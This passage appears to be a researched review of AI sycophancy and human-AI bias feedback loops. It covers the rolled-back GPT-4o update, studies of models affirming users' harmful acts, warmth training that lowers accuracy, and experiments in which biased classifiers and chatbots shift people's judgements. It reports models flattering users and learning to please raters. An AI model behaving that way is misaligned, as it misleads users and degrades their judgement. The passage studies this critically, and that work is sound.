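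The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users seemed to like it.

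By Sunday 27 April the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company said in its first public statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted on Willison's blog (2025).

### How often models side with the user

The GPT-4o update was an unusually bad case, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models affirm what their users have done or plan to do. The models included GPT-5, an earlier version of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models. The prompts were 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 sentences that mention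 potentially harmful acts.

The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. Human answers to the advice requests affirmed the user in 39 per cent of cases. In the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, the models' rates average about 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate.

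These rates include only answers that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's action. Most answers from both people and models did neither. When those answers are counted, the models explicitly affirmed the user in about 25 per cent of cases and people in about 12 per cent. The ratio is still about two, but the difference falls to 13 points, and two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, are no longer clearly above the human level. The human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend would be, so some of the remaining gap could be ordinary politeness.

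The models sided with the writer on 51 per cent of the Reddit posts. The human figure was zero because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts where the forum's verdict blamed the writer. The models had to choose between two labels, so random answers would have sided with about half the writers. The models often contradicted the forum, but this result doesn't by itself show that they favoured the user. When they could answer freely, they sided with the writer 56 per cent of the time.

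The average for the potentially harmful acts was 47 per cent, again counting only answers that took a clear side. One person considered falsely claiming to have sent documents earlier, and another considered copying a former supervisor's signature onto submitted work. Rates ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5's 57 per cent is hard to interpret because the model took a clear side on only 8 per cent of these prompts. The study gives no human rate for these prompts.

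Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. In their separate experiments, participants rated the affirming replies as higher in quality, and training on such ratings rewards sycophancy.

### Why warmth can reduce accuracy

Training a model to be friendlier can also make it more sycophantic. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer tone, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested the models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

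The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) compares language models with versions trained to be warmer. It gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models' replies dismiss this as a hoax, but a warm model's reply might call coughing "an interesting response". The original models made errors on 4 to 35 per cent of questions, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. This is less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, and no single task had an average increase above 8.6 points. The difference was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

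To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, which lost some general knowledge. They could still answer correctly, so a developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

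Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the conflict between warmth and truth comes from human writing. People who want to be kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting someone, so a model that learns to sound kind may learn to do the same. The researchers did not trace the habit to particular training texts, and the rewriting itself may have softened some corrections. The result also doesn't mean that a model has to choose between warmth and truth. A doctor can comfort a frightened patient and still explain that coughing won't stop a heart attack.

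### What developers do about it

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also promised to block a release over faults in a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

Other measures change the training. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering a reply's score when it agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. They have not tried this on a real model, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a user only hints at an opinion. Bhattacharjee's team recommends checking the votes before training, so that agreeing replies don't win mainly when the user needs correcting.

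The user's wording matters too. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that sycophancy varies with the type of input, the perspective it is written from and how certain the user claims to be. Anna might get a different answer if she asked why her sister had cancelled instead of saying that her sister doesn't care.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, offers some evidence of recent progress. It describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but also reports slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging. A developer who tracked only sycophancy could miss this increase, because a model that criticised every plan would get an excellent score. Bhattacharjee's grader therefore treats a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault.

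## Do people become more biased after working with a biased machine?

A chatbot that sides with Anna too readily does little lasting harm if she soon forgets its verdict. The feedback loop continues only if the chatbot's bias later affects her own judgement. To test this, researchers need people's unaided answers, because someone can follow a recommendation today and judge exactly as before tomorrow.

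### The face experiment

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran the best-known tests of this kind, with 1,401 participants in all. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Most of this small bias came from the first quarter of the trials, when the figure was 57 per cent, compared with 52 per cent afterwards.

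The researchers then trained an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on these 5,000 answers. The program labelled 65 per cent of new face groups "more sad". When they trained the same program on the correct answers instead, it was right 96 per cent of the time and had almost no bias.

Next, 50 new people did the task, first alone and then with the classifier. In the second part, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change theirs. People learned the classifier's bias towards "more sad", and it showed in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9 per cent when people worked alone to 56.3 per cent on average with the classifier, and to 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials.

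To test whether people would have the same effect on each other, Glickman and Sharot replaced the classifier with human participants, who studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces. They said "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, which is not reliably different from the original 53. In two further versions, the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's or a person's answers as an AI's.

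| Whose answers people saw | What the researchers told them | Average rise in "more sad" answers | Switched when the other answer disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's | An AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| The classifier's | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| Other people's | An AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| Other people's | Another person | 0.9 points (could be chance) | 11% |

Both the answers and the label made a difference. People were much more willing to switch when they thought the answer came from an AI, perhaps because they expected it to be better at the task. If so, it was reasonable to learn from it. The table also shows that people picked up the classifier's lean even when they believed it was a person, which qualifies the claim that only machines spread bias in this way. A human adviser with an equally strong lean would probably have influenced them too, but the human advisers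 in the experiment had little bias to pass on.

### How a slight lean becomes a rule

The classifier's bias was about five times as large as the bias in its training data. The reason is that people's answers were noisy: only 63 per cent of them were correct. Suppose that many face groups look alike to the program, and that people called them "more sad" 53 times in 100. If the program answers "more sad" every time, it matches people's answers in 53 per cent of cases. If it says "more sad" in a random 53 per cent of cases, as people did, it matches them in only

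0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 50.2 per cent of cases.

Training rewards the classifier for matching the labels, so it favours always giving the more likely answer. This has little effect when the labels are clean, because the classifier can find the right answer in the faces. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the classifier on labels with the same small bias but different amounts of noise. Bias here means the number of percentage points above the correct 50 per cent.

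| Labels used for training | Bias in the labels | Bias of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean to "more sad" | 3 | 50 |

In the last case, the classifier labeled every group "more sad". Training on human feedback can similarly turn a 60-to-40 preference for taking Anna's side into near certainty. We should therefore expect the most amplification on questions where people disagree a lot and there is little evidence to settle them, as is often true of family quarrels.

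### One pass through the loop

Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but their experiment only followed bias from people to a classifier and from the classifier to other people. They never retrained the classifier on the second group's answers. Those answers were more biased than the ones it first learned from, so a classifier trained on them might well have been more biased than the original. Nobody has tested this, and people's bias was still below the classifier's when the trials ended.

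The gain over a full pass is also hard to estimate from these results. Dividing the 11 points in the final block by the original 3 gives nearly 4, but the two figures come from different people, and practice had removed the second group's own bias before they started working with the classifier. The experiment does show that a machine can bring back a beginner's error that people had already corrected.

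No other team seems to have repeated the face experiment exactly. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins complains that many studies in this field are too small and that fewer than one in ten of the papers he has read make their data openly available, though he doesn't name this paper. Glickman and Sharot used pilot studies to choose group sizes that would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting each key effect. But with groups of 50, the size of the effects is still uncertain, and the 95 per cent interval for the average of 56.3 per cent runs from 54 to 59.

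### Accurate machines and biased pictures

The same paper includes a test in which people started with no bias. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. Each person worked with an accurate algorithm, one whose estimates were about 25 points too high, and one that made random errors of the same average size. Here too, people gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's.

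Working with the biased algorithm raised people's own bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they took on less than a tenth of its error. In a follow-up, 50 people who worked longer, and only with the biased algorithm, ended up answering about 5 points too high on average, and their bias grew over time. The algorithm with random errors produced no reliable bias.

The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and the improvement was larger in a longer follow-up. The same kind of learning can therefore correct people or mislead them, depending on what they learn from. People thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the two effects were about equally large.

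In a test closer to ordinary life, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that makes pictures from text, for photographs of financial managers. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures, although men of all races make up 44 per cent of financial managers in the United States. Participants looked at six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the AI's pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28 to 27 per cent.

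This shift is harder to interpret than the other results. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that the question has no definitive right answer, though they argue from population figures that the white man is not the obvious choice. People also chose right after seeing the pictures, so it's unclear whether the change lasted minutes or months. The paper doesn't establish how long any of its effects last.

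### After the machine is gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) gives some evidence that people keep a bias learned from an AI after they stop using it. Participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. A sample counted as diseased if it had more dark cells than light ones (or the reverse, for some participants). When the help stopped, participants went on making the AI's errors. People could do this simple task well on their own, so the participants had learned mistakes from the AI that they would otherwise have avoided.

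The same researchers later tested warnings as a remedy in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Students classified 60 samples with a biased AI and then 25 without it. Some learned beforehand that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and others that it was right 80 per cent of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but the one about errors did more to stop students from following wrong advice and picking up the bias. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped, but it did not remove the problem. In the last experiment, people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

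These tests lasted a single session and used fictitious patients. Vicente and Matute cite a case study from real medicine in which clinicians' decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions. The researchers who did the case study thought the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them without meaning to. A case study is weaker evidence than an experiment, but this one suggests that professionals can be influenced too.

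### Screening job applicants

Many employers who use AI in hiring rely on a person to catch its mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well human review guards against racial bias.

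The researchers gave 528 Americans a job description and five résumés. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men (both from the same group), and the fifth was unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other. Each participant made the choice once without AI and three times with recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate an AI. For the "moderate" recommendations, the researchers set the strength of the bias by running résumés through three real language models. The "severe" recommendations included only candidates from one group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as computer systems analyst.

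| The AI's recommendations | Chance that people chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One from each group | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices matched its rates so closely that the difference could be due to chance. When it was severely biased, their choices were slightly less biased than the AI's. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs.

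These are very large effects, but the design made them likely. The four qualified résumés were about equally good, so participants had little reason not to take the AI's suggestion. The result doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate. When one candidate was clearly worse, the AI never recommended him, so nobody had to overrule it to reject him. The participants were also recruited from an online panel, and many had little experience of hiring. In real hiring, though, reviewers often have many similar résumés and very little time, and a tie-breaker that always favours the same group would result in discrimination.

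Doubting the AI protected people from its bias only in some cases. Among people who said its recommendations were unimportant to them, choices moved by 4 points on average when a severe bias matched the stereotype that links white men with high-status jobs, but by 49 points when an equally severe bias ran the other way. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in the University of Washington report, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the task seemed to make choices about 13 per cent less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically reliable.

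Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, treat the results as evidence that AI can override people's own judgement. The experiment doesn't show that AI changed that judgement. Wilson and colleagues always ran the round without AI first, so they could not see whether people would choose differently on their own after working with a biased AI.

The same limit applies to a set of experiments on gender stereotypes, in which people still had the advice in front of them when they chose. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) had 782 people pick character traits to fit photographs of strangers, first alone and then with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than before.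 Suggestions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed people's usual bias, though they spread less easily. These contradicting suggestions worked better when GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote them up as a description of the person than when they appeared as bare traits.

### Can the bias return through training data?

So far the loop has run from people to machine and back to people. It closes when the next machine is trained on the answers that the first one influenced. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) analyzes what happens then most clearly. It describes a hypothetical program that labels photographs people post online. Later versions learn from those posts, so some of their training labels come from the program itself.

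Their example is a set of pictures of women in hospital clothes, with nothing to show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the pictures are labelled "nurse". A program that always picks the likelier label will label every new picture "nurse". If there are as many new pictures as old ones, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A program that labels a random two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" gets more of them wrong but keeps the share at 67 per cent.

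This is the condition for stability: a model's outputs should behave like samples from its training data. Write δ for the largest gap between a model's bias and the bias of the data it learned from. If people add m new examples in each round and the model adds k, then

total growth in bias ≤ ((m + k) / m) × δ,

however many rounds there are. If the model produces 80 per cent of the new examples, the factor is 5. A model with a δ of 1 point can then never drift more than 5 points from the original human data. Glickman and Sharot's classifier had a gap of at least 12 points, since it answered 65 per cent where its data had 53. With the same mix of examples the limit would be 60 points, which rules out nothing.

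Taori and Hashimoto then retrained real models over many rounds. When an image classifier learned from data in which half the pictures showed dogs, its share of "dog" answers grew by only 0.8 points in 90 rounds, even with 80 per cent machine-made labels. Its accuracy improved as the data grew. The bias was much larger for gender labels. For activities where 70 per cent of the people in the data had female labels, the first model gave female labels 90 per cent of the time before the loop began, and 16 rounds raised the figure to 97 per cent.

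Whether a language model stays stable in a feedback loop can depend on how it chooses its words. GPT-2, a small early model, stayed fairly stable when it picked each word at random, weighted by how likely the word was. When it searched for the most probable sentence instead, the number of quotation marks in its text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over the rounds. The share of toxic text fell from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent under the same method, so a loop can also amplify a change for the better.

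Chatbots usually choose words partly at random too, but training on human feedback has already made their output less faithful to what people write, and the randomness doesn't undo that.

Taori and Hashimoto's guarantee also depends on the human examples never changing. The system's bias stays limited because people keep supplying labels with the original, smaller bias. The face experiment suggests that working with a biased model may shift people's own answers. If so, the human-labeled data changes too, and the limit no longer applies.

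### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop between people and language models in which people do change. It defines lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas comes to dominate and persists while the alternatives die out. It predicts that the loop will eventually lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, many people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each of them keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors but no bias. A chatbot collects everyone's current belief, combines the beliefs and reports the result back. Each person then treats the report as independent evidence, although their own earlier belief is already part of it. They become more confident than they should be, the chatbot collects their greater confidence, and the same evidence gets counted again. If there are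 n people, the group ends up with a false belief when

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Here λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means taking the other side's confidence at face value. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Below it, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

In this model the loop creates a bias where there was none. The early measurements contain only noise, but everyone's confidence in them grows so fast that later measurements can no longer correct the result. The theorem doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up, and even a tiny error counts as false. The threshold is also harder to pass than the example suggests. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each voice less weight as a group grows. If a chatbot with n users gave each of them a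 weight of 1/n, the left-hand side would be λ₂, and any discount users applied to the chatbot's confidence would prevent lock-in. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than its users.

The team next simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each holding an opinion on a political or social question from Reddit. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority" that had summarised their own views. On all four questions, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. Some convergence was to be expected, because the researchers had instructed the copies to trust the authority and the copies received no new evidence. Language models may also agree with one another more readily than people do.

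The team analysed about 740,000 real users' conversations with ChatGPT models, taken from a public collection covering a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop narrows people's ideas, variety should fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The team also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new version of a model replaced the old one. On their main measure, it turned downwards at all three dates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis gave a downward result, but only two of the results were statistically reliable.

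Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may simply be better at certain tasks and so draw more requests for them. Less varied messages also don't mean that people share false beliefs, since people can ask about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them.

### Words people pick up from chatbots

Researchers have followed the influence of chatbots furthest into ordinary life by studying vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast", far more often than people did. Because a writer can paste such words into a text without adopting them, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines speech. Its latest version analyses unscripted conversation in more than 800,000 podcast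 episodes published up to April 2026.

The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated, with an interval from 22 to 63 per cent. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in earlier years.

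They also tested the effect directly in an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that said, for example, "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

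Saying "mug" is not an error of judgement, and people pick up words from one another in much the same way. Yakura and colleagues report that the effect is about as large as in studies of conversations between people. The difference is that many people talk to the same few systems. Researchers had hoped that fresh human language would keep later models from drifting as more machine-written text entered their training data. If people's speech already carries the habits of earlier models, it is no longer an independent check. Wilson and Caliskan expect models trained on such speech to exaggerate those habits further.

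By contrast, the use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell, ending 15 per cent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. Yakura and colleagues think both changes contributed to the fall. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than before.

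## Does an agreeable chatbot change what people believe and decide?

The classifier in the face experiment was biased in the same direction for everyone, while a sycophantic chatbot favors whatever view its user already holds. If Anna and her sister both consult one about the cancelled visit, it encourages each of them in her own view, and if that strengthens their views, they end up further apart. Several teams have tested this. Some found that agreeable chatbots harden people's views, but the test with the widest range of decisions found that people who leaned opposite ways moved closer together.

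### Quarrels

Cheng and colleagues, who measured how often models side with their users, also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at the centre of one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit. In each conflict, the forum had blamed that person and GPT-4o had not. Without knowing the forum's verdict, participants read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a chatbot that endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others talked to one that disapproved.

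Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after endorsement than after disapproval.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
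| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would come back for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were much smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people who have lived through a quarrel already have a firm view of it. The 95 per cent intervals still excluded zero, running from 0.81 to 1.26 points for feeling in the right and from −0.75 to −0.22 for willingness to repair. Nobody checked whether participants later made up with the other person. The closest measure of behaviour was the messages they wrote to that person, in which 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50 per cent after endorsement.

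The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them. Neither change reliably affected how much the replies swayed people's judgement, although participants trusted the adviser more when they thought it was human. The replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

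These numbers measure the difference between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. They don't show how much of that difference comes from flattery, because the disapproving chatbot could have made people reconsider while the endorsing one had no effect. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison; they had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

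*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, made by having a model strip affirming language from its own replies. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person involved more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. In a separate three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not reliably more certain than users of the neutral one.

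Much of the gap in Cheng's experiments may therefore come from the disapproval. But the two teams asked different questions, and Anna could feel less need to apologise without blaming her sister any more than before. If people read neutral replies as approval, a neutral chatbot may also have made them a little surer of themselves, which would hide part of the agreeable chatbot's effect.

### Political opinions

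*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on politics with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how they worked. In the first, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to affirm the participant's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no instructions. A control group chatted with it about cats and dogs. The later experiments added the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the models GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

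Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People also came away from the sycophantic ones with a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. But the effect on attitudes seems to depend on the instruction to affirm, since the standard models had no such effect in these experiments, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

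The third experiment separated the facts a chatbot presents from the validation it offers. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment of the conversation. A chatbot that offers no validation could therefore still strengthen someone's opinion by presenting only facts that support it.

### Guessing a rule

People can also mislead themselves by looking only for evidence that fits what they already believe, which is a form of confirmation bias. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 with a guessing game. Players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to find the rule. Many guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", and test it with numbers like 8, 10, 12. Wason's rule was that the numbers increase, so 8, 10, 12 fits both rules and the test can't reveal the mistake.

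In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had a chatbot, GPT-5.1, supply the numbers instead. Their rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The first set was always 2, 4, 6, and the chatbot supplied the other two sets. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

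| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Most guesses were wrong, so losing confidence was usually the right response. The uninstructed chatbot had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Few participants found the rule with either chatbot, and on average participants became surer of their answers. Another group used a chatbot told to praise their thinking but given no guidance on the numbers, and 11.8 per cent of that group found the rule. As in the political experiments, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the compliments.

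The difference between fitting and contradicting numbers, 8.4 against 14.1 per cent, could be due to chance. The gap of almost 24 points between random numbers and the uninstructed chatbot comes from an analysis that Batista and Griffiths had not planned. In the random group, 16 per cent of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those who saw fitting numbers, but that is too few to explain the gap. Nobody played without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the uninstructed one was worse than no help.

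Anna can make the same mistake about her sister. If she suggests that her sister is selfish and the chatbot lists signs of selfishness, she will recognise her sister's cancelled visits in the list. But her sister could also be cancelling because she is overworked.

### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who had no chatbot. In March 2026 they asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30. For example, participants divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, decided how much of $3 to share with a stranger, or estimated a tax bill. Most of the decisions could affect their pay or someone else's.

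Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot had ordinary instructions, and a more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Some conversations used GPT-5.2 and others used GPT-4o.

Even the ordinary version was sycophantic. The researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the options and had another model mark which ones the chatbot raised. On average, 62 per cent of the arguments the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. In all 30 tasks, the chatbot also agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

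If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already lean, it should widen the gap

D = (average choice of people leaning up) − (average choice of people leaning down).

"Up" means towards the larger amount, or towards one of the two options in a yes-or-no decision. The gap is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's choices vary on a task. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, each group had moved about 0.11 towards the other, which made the gap 0.22, or about a fifth, smaller. It shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many of these the change could be due to chance. Only the task about how much people would pay for coffee showed even weak evidence of a wider gap.

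One conversation shows how an agreeable chatbot can change what someone decides. A participant was leaning towards the savings account. The chatbot agreed that peace of mind was worth having, then asked whether an 80/20 split would feel better. The participant put $200 in the stock fund.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields what a sycophantic chatbot would do in these tasks, and 82 per cent wrongly predicted a wider gap. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made them think of its dangers. They were also predicting a slightly different outcome, measured with confidence ratings instead of yes-or-no choices. On that measure the gap shrank by 0.13.

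With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77 per cent, and the convergence produced by the ordinary advice almost disappeared. The gap was 0.03 smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra agreement did not drive people further apart than they would have been on their own.

Convergence is not always an improvement. The ordinary chatbot's advice helped in the seven tasks that had a correct answer, reducing people's average error by 0.12 standard deviations. The other 23 tasks had no correct answer. Two people may share different amounts with a stranger because they care about different things, and it's not obvious that they choose better when they choose more alike. Participants felt more confident about these decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot. But they felt even more confident after talking to the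 more sycophantic one, which had barely changed their choices, so their confidence is weak evidence that they had decided well.

### How both results can be right

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Cheng's team compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared a chatbot with none. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the more sycophantic chatbot left the gap between people almost unchanged compared with no chatbot, but left them 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did. Had they tested only the two chatbots, they would have reported that sycophancy divides people. The extra sycophancy made the advice worse at bringing people together, but the advice still did not drive them apart.

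The comparison can't explain everything, because Rathje and colleagues had a control group too. Their sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme, but the more sycophantic chatbot in the decision tasks did not make choices more extreme. The subject probably matters, because people already have opinions about gun control that are tied to their sense of who they are, and few people feel that way about a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects like gun control.

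Quarrels also differ in the facts available to the chatbot. On tax brackets or the stock market, it can give everyone the same facts, whichever way they lean, and this brings their views closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence in conversations where the chatbot's replies contained more checkable facts. But when Anna and her sister each ask about the cancelled visit, the chatbot has only the asker's account, and the two accounts differ. Even an unbiased chatbot could offer them little that would bring them closer. Choices also converged on the moral tasks among the 30, but none of those tasks was about a participant's own relationships, and everyone read the same description of the problem.

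The outcome measures also differ. People risk no money by saying they were in the right, while a careless tax estimate could lose a participant a $3 bonus. Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people, with no money at stake, how sure they were that the right choice lay on the side they had leaned towards, and the ordinary chatbot did not move these answers further apart either.

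### Do people allow for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and correct for it, as one might with a friend who praises everybody's cooking. In their mathematical model, the chatbot has some evidence s about the best choice, and shifts its advice by an amount β towards the user's leaning. The user expects a shift of b, subtracts it, and gives what remains a weight of w against their own view. If the two users' views were G apart at the start, then

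change in the gap = w × [2(β − b) − G].

When people expect exactly as much flattery as they get, β − b is zero and the gap shrinks by w × G, however sycophantic the chatbot is. In an invented example, one person plans to put $300 in the stock fund and another $700. The chatbot's evidence points to $500, and both people give its advice half the weight (w = 0.5).

| Shift towards the user | Shift the user expects | Advice to the two people | What they choose | Gap (was $400) |
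|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $400 and $600 | $400 and $600 | $200 |
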